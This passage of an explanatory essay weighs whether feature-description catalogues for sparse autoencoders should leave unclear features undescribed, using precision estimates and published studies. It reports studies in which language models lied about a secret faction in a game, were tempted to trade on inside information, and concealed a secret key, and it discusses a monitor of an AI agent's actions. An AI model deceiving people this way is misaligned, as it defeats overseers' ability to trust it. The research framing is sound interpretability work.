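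The last row shows that higher precision isn't always worth the loss of right descriptions. If 95% of features have a pattern, precision without refusal is already 0.76, and the same pipeline raises it to only 0.79 while removing more right descriptions than wrong ones. Refusal is then worthwhile only if a wrong description does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. With π = 0.5, the harm need only be a ninth of the good. How much a catalogue can gain from refusal therefore depends on how many features are unclear, which is disputed.

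The formula keeps *a* fixed when *s* changes, which assumes that the explainer is equally likely to refuse features it would have described correctly and features it would have described incorrectly. A pipeline that mainly refuses the latter would do better than the table shows.

### Rough values from two studies

Kim and colleagues' study suggests more realistic values of s and r for a catalogue that keeps a description only if DECODE labels the feature as well-explained. With fixed cut-offs on the scores, s would be 0.84 and r would be 0.42, because the cut-offs accepted 58% of the noisy features. The midpoints of the three experts' ranges give s = 0.65 and r = 0.77. With π = 0.5 and a = 0.8 as before, the cut-offs give a precision of 0.47 at 71% coverage, and the experts give 0.59 at 44%. The experts remove far more wrong descriptions than the cut-offs do, but they also remove about 2,300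 right ones, compared with 1,050 for the cut-offs. These values come from a set with many hard cases, so both methods may do better on ordinary features.

The features that Meng and colleagues inspected by hand are a less favourable case. Their counts of clear features and accurate descriptions give π = 0.225 and a = 0.51, so precision without refusal is 11.5%. With s = 0.9 and r = 0.7, refusal would roughly double precision to 24%, but about three quarters of the remaining descriptions would still be wrong.

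### Searching for deception

People who search a catalogue see only the entries that match their query, so a few invented descriptions can matter a lot for a rare topic. Suppose five features in the example dictionary respond to deception and are described correctly, and one in 1,000 of the wrong descriptions also mentions deception. Without refusal, a search for deception returns the five real features and about ten false ones. With s = 0.9 and r = 0.7, it returns on average 4.5 real features and about four false ones.

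DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, used descriptions in this way. They gave language models the transcript of a party game in which the model secretly leads one faction and the other players ask which side it is on. A truthful answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers looked at features in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs with descriptions such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Most of these features were inactive in most examples of lying, and only one, about secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

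DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature to change what the model does. They steered more than 100 features of Llama 3.3 70B related to deception, but the model kept lying about its faction. Steering a feature described as being about bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. They conclude that the descriptions may be inaccurate or that the SAE may not capture how the model lies. They call the findings preliminary, and some models played only two games.

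A third possibility is that the descriptions correctly identify the text that activates a feature but don't show how the model behaves. A feature that responds to stories about betrayal may not be active when the model itself misleads someone. Templeton and colleagues, who found features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, warn against reading much into their existence, because knowing about lies is different from telling them. Refusing to describe unclear features can remove search results based on invented descriptions, but it can't make a correct description of text evidence about the model's behaviour.

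### Reading circuits

Descriptions also help researchers read attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another as a model answers a particular prompt. A reader follows a chain of features and uses their descriptions to work out what the model did, so one wrong description can invalidate the whole account.

Suppose we draw 1,000 chains of three features at random from the example dictionary. Without refusal, every chain has three descriptions, and all three are right in about 64 chains (0.4³, or 6.4%). With refusal, only about 216 chains (0.6³, or 21.6%) have three descriptions, and all three are right in about 47 of those. The other 784 have a visible gap, where the reader knows to look at the examples. Refusal therefore slightly reduces the share of all chains that a reader can interpret correctly, from 6.4% to 4.7%, but it raises the share of fully described chains that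 are right from 6.4% to 21.6%.

An explainer that sees the prompt behind the graph may describe an unclear feature in whatever way fits the prompt. To prevent this, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives the explainer the activating text, the promoted tokens and the original prompt, but allows it to use the prompt only to resolve ambiguity, "not as proof by itself". Otherwise, an unclear feature that happened to be active on a question about Texas could be labelled a Texas feature, and the graph would then seem to confirm the label.

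### Explaining a probe

When a probe is trained on SAE features, the descriptions of the features it relies on are supposed to explain its decisions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they found the single feature that best separated the two classes and had GPT-4o describe it.

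Some of the best features had descriptions that didn't fit the task. The table shows several, with each feature's AUROC on the task.

| Task | AUROC | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the country Italy? | 0.989 | names of researchers and scientific authors |
| Is the country the United Kingdom? | 0.978 | professional roles, locations, and organizations |
| Is the headline clickbait? | 0.967 | specific events, activities, or items in particular locations |
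| Is the text short? | 1.000 | mathematical or programming notation |
| Did a language model write the text? | 0.816 | statistical or numerical data and measurements |

Kantamneni and colleagues consider the first three descriptions imperfect, because a feature that recognises Italy almost perfectly evidently responds to more than the names of scientists. In other cases the problem was in the dataset. The feature for short texts also did well on several news tasks, which suggested that a probe could solve those tasks using text length alone.

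For the last task, the feature's description was misleading and the dataset was flawed. The description pointed towards statistics, but when the researchers read the feature's activations, they found that it responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation. They then discovered that the machine-written texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. Since they found the flaw through the activating examples, an entry with examples and no description would have served them at least as well. They could also find the same flaw with an ordinary probe that used no SAE.

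The team also used descriptions to decide which features to remove from a probe. For a task about whether a sentence contains "living room", OpenAI's o1 ranked eight features by how relevant their descriptions seemed. It put a feature about living rooms first and one about laboratory equipment last. On a new test set translated into French, the laboratory feature had an AUROC of 0.648 and the living-room feature 0.640, the two highest values of the eight. That difference is too small to mean much with 300 test examples, but anyone who trusted the ranking would have dropped a feature that did as well on this test as the one they kept. Removing features by description improved the probe on two of the three tasks they tried.

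Such mistakes matter most where the descriptions are the reason for using SAE features. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) describes a monitor built at the bank Barclays. Before an AI agent acts, the monitor predicts whether the agent needs an external tool and how risky the action would be. A probe on the model's raw activity predicted tool need correctly 82% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 81% for Gemma 3 27B. With SAE features, accuracy fell to 75% and 71%. The researchers still prefer the SAE version because an auditor can see which features led to a warning.

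Gemma's top five features for risk are convincing because their descriptions are all about passwords, logins or account security. GPT-OSS's top features include ones described as "motivation / overcoming challenges" and "notable figures, formal declarations". An auditor can't tell from these whether the monitor relies on something irrelevant or the descriptions are wrong. Tatsat and Shater treat Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check and their own as short aids for the reader. If many of the descriptions are wrong, using the monitor means accepting lower accuracy in return for explanations that aren't very informative.

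### Missing and unsupported entries

Users of Neuronpedia in 2026 also found entries with no description, or with nothing to support the one they had. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, chose training data for language models according to which features of Gemma 3 12B it strongly activates. They looked up the four features that their method ranked highest:

| Rank | Description | Activating examples |
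|---|---|---|
| 1 | possessive 's | none |
| 2 | numbers after quotes | spaces before numbers, and the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's" |
| 3 | none | none |
| 4 | quotation marks followed by numbers | none |

Swift and Psounis could check only one description, and it fitted its examples poorly. They had hoped that people could review what their method selects, and they name the state of the descriptions as a barrier.

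Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a larger sample in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. They asked Gemma 3 27B to rate news summaries and found 140 features in layer 53 that were active more often on summaries experts had rated well, or more often on ones experts had rated badly. Probes on these features matched the experts' ratings more closely than the model's own ratings did on three of four criteria. Neuronpedia had descriptions for 113 of the features and none for the other 27.

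Of the 140 features, 36 had descriptions about numbers or quantities, 21 about code or markup, and 6 about greetings. Another 50 had descriptions with no evident connection to judging text. A search for words related to the four criteria matched 13% of the entries, but mostly by accident, as when "statement of fact" matched "fact". Only a few descriptions, such as "errors and mistakes", were clearly relevant.

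These descriptions may still be right. Haldar and colleagues recorded the activations just before the model gave its rating, so they expected features for numbers. They also point out that the explainer saw top activating examples from general web text, which may not show what a feature contributes to a particular task. Their results show that a catalogue can be of little help with a specialised question, but they don't measure how many of its descriptions are wrong.

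Gaps in a catalogue can also affect which features researchers present. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) looked for features of a small Gemma 3 model that correlate with types of meaning, such as sensory, social and time-related. The most strongly correlated features were often missing from Neuronpedia, which covered only four of the model's layers, so the paper shows the most strongly correlated features that Neuronpedia included. The feature it shows for time is described as "Value-laden outcomes, advantages and setbacks".

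A reader can't tell from an empty entry why it is empty. The explainer may have refused to describe the feature because it found no pattern, the pipeline may have failed, or nobody may have run it on that feature yet.

### The case against refusing

A feature with no description does not appear in any search by topic. In the example dictionary, the pipeline that refuses fairly well also refuses about 820 features that have a pattern, so people who search for the topics of those features will not find them. Even an inaccurate description can help people find a feature, as "references to coffee" does for the "coff" feature.

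The missing features may also be the ones that matter most. Nearly a fifth of the features that Haldar and colleagues found had no description, and one of Swift and Psounis's top four had none either. If explainers have the most trouble with concepts that people don't have a word for, refusals will be most common where a researcher has the most to learn. The loss could then be much more serious than it looks from the number 820 alone.

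A refusal can also go out of date. A feature that one explainer can't describe may be easy for a later one, or for the same one with better evidence, as with the neuron that promotes "John". If the refusal is marked as final in the catalogue, nobody will try to explain the feature again.

Refusal may make people trust the remaining descriptions too much. Someone who knows that a catalogue leaves out unclear features may assume that every description in it is correct. In the example, 40% of the remaining descriptions are still wrong.

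The first three objections are good reasons to keep refused features in the catalogue, but not to invent descriptions for them. An invented topic helps people find a feature only by luck. Researchers can also find features without using descriptions. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) searched for features by their effect. It gave a model prompts about a secret key and counted the answer as honest if the model revealed the key. It then strengthened or weakened one feature at a time by five times its activation, and kept the feature if this changed the answer from honest to deceptive or the reverse. The search found 112 features, and an undescribed feature could qualify as easily as any other.

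DeLeeuw and colleagues also had some success without descriptions. They used 149 prompts to tempt Llama 70B to trade on inside information, and plotted the activations of about 65,000 features that had no descriptions. Responses in which the model made the trade formed separate clusters from those in which it refused. The plots don't show whether the responses would separate in the same way on new prompts, and the clusters may partly reflect differences in the wording of the prompts.

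The example pipeline refuses about 6,550 features, and a simple explainer can retry them cheaply. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for delphi, new descriptions for all of them would cost just over $1, and detection scores about $39. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agents would cost between $2,600 and $11,100 for the same features, so it would make sense to save the agents for refused features that someone needs.

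### What a refusal entry could record

A refusal is more useful if it comes with a reason. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024), a philosophical study of classifiers that can decline to answer, distinguishes abstaining because an input is an outlier from abstaining because it is ambiguous. It also reports the argument that abstentions can show people where they need more information. Feature description has similar cases. If no description fits a feature's examples, a different kind of evidence may help. If two descriptions each fit half the examples, the feature may need both.

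A refusal entry could have four fields:

| Field | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | no shared pattern, several patterns, too few examples, or no description that passed the score cut-off | to decide what to try next |
| Evidence | the activating examples, the promoted tokens, the scores and the rejected descriptions | to let readers judge for themselves |
| Explainer | the model, the prompt and the number of attempts | to show how hard the pipeline tried |
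| Date | when the pipeline refused | to identify refusals that are due for another attempt |

The reason for a refusal should lead to an action, as DECODE's categories are meant to. But the labels in that study were too unreliable for diagnosing single features, so an entry should record what the pipeline observed, such as "no description scored above 0.66", rather than a guess about the feature, such as "noise".

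The evidence should include the corpus and its languages, since a pattern may be missing from one corpus and clear in another. Karne also found that features can be much less reliable in some languages and scripts. Rejected descriptions should appear below the examples, where they are less likely to influence the reader. Ordinary searches should exclude them, but an option to include them would help people who would rather sort through false hits than miss a feature.

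For the transcoder feature whose examples ranged from African history to guides to Venice, the entry could record that none of the eight similarity comparisons reached the threshold, and list "hashtags" as a rejected description. That would tell a reader more than "hashtags" alone. Features that no pipeline has processed need a separate status, so that an empty field is never used both for them and for features the pipeline declined to describe.

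### What catalogue makers should report

Readers can learn little about precision from an average score, since in 735 of the 1,001 fuzzing runs Chen examined, a rule that ignores the description beat the score Neuronpedia displays. Catalogue makers should at least report coverage next to the average, so that readers can see how many features the pipeline left out to reach it.

In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models rated how coherent each feature's examples were and gave the feature either a short label or the answer "no clear concept". The share of features with a label was 100% for a standard SAE, 96% for a version that needs less storage, and 84% for one compressed much further. Each design was tested on only 25 features, so the drop from 96% to 84% is three features. A catalogue can report this share for its whole dictionary without extra work.

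Coverage figures also need a stated denominator. About 65% of the features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were dead, so a pipeline that described every live feature would cover 100% of the live features but only about 35% of the dictionary. Reporting dead, unprocessed and refused features separately avoids this ambiguity.

Estimating precision requires people to check a random sample of descriptions. If 120 out of 200 are right, precision is 60%, give or take about 7 percentage points. People should also check a random sample of 200 refused features, because a pipeline can reach high precision by describing only the easiest features. If coverage is 60% and 25 of the 200 refused features have a pattern, the pipeline has wrongly refused about 12.5% of the remaining 40%, or 5% of the dictionary.

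In the DECODE study, experts took 45 to 56 seconds to judge whether a feature's descriptions were adequate, and building the more careful reference set of 233 features took about eight hours. Checking 200 features would therefore take three to seven hours, at a modest cost of about $200 to $500 at the experts' rate of $70 an hour. A second annotator doubles the time and cost but is worth having, because the experts differed in how strict they were. On the 33 features that at least two of them had labelled, taking the majority view changed 21 labels and left nine more correct than before.

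*From Input to Output* (2026), which describes features by both their activating text and their effect, follows part of this practice. Two annotators rated 40 features, and the paper reports their ratings separately. They agreed closely with each other, and their judgments of whether an interpretation was plausible matched the system's for 38 and 37 of the features. But the sample deliberately covers low, middle and high scores, so it can be used to test whether the score agrees with people, but not to estimate how many descriptions in a catalogue are wrong. A sample of 40 would also be too small for that estimate, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Plausibility is an easier standard to meet than accuracy, so annotators who check a catalogue should also see texts that fit the description but don't activate the feature.
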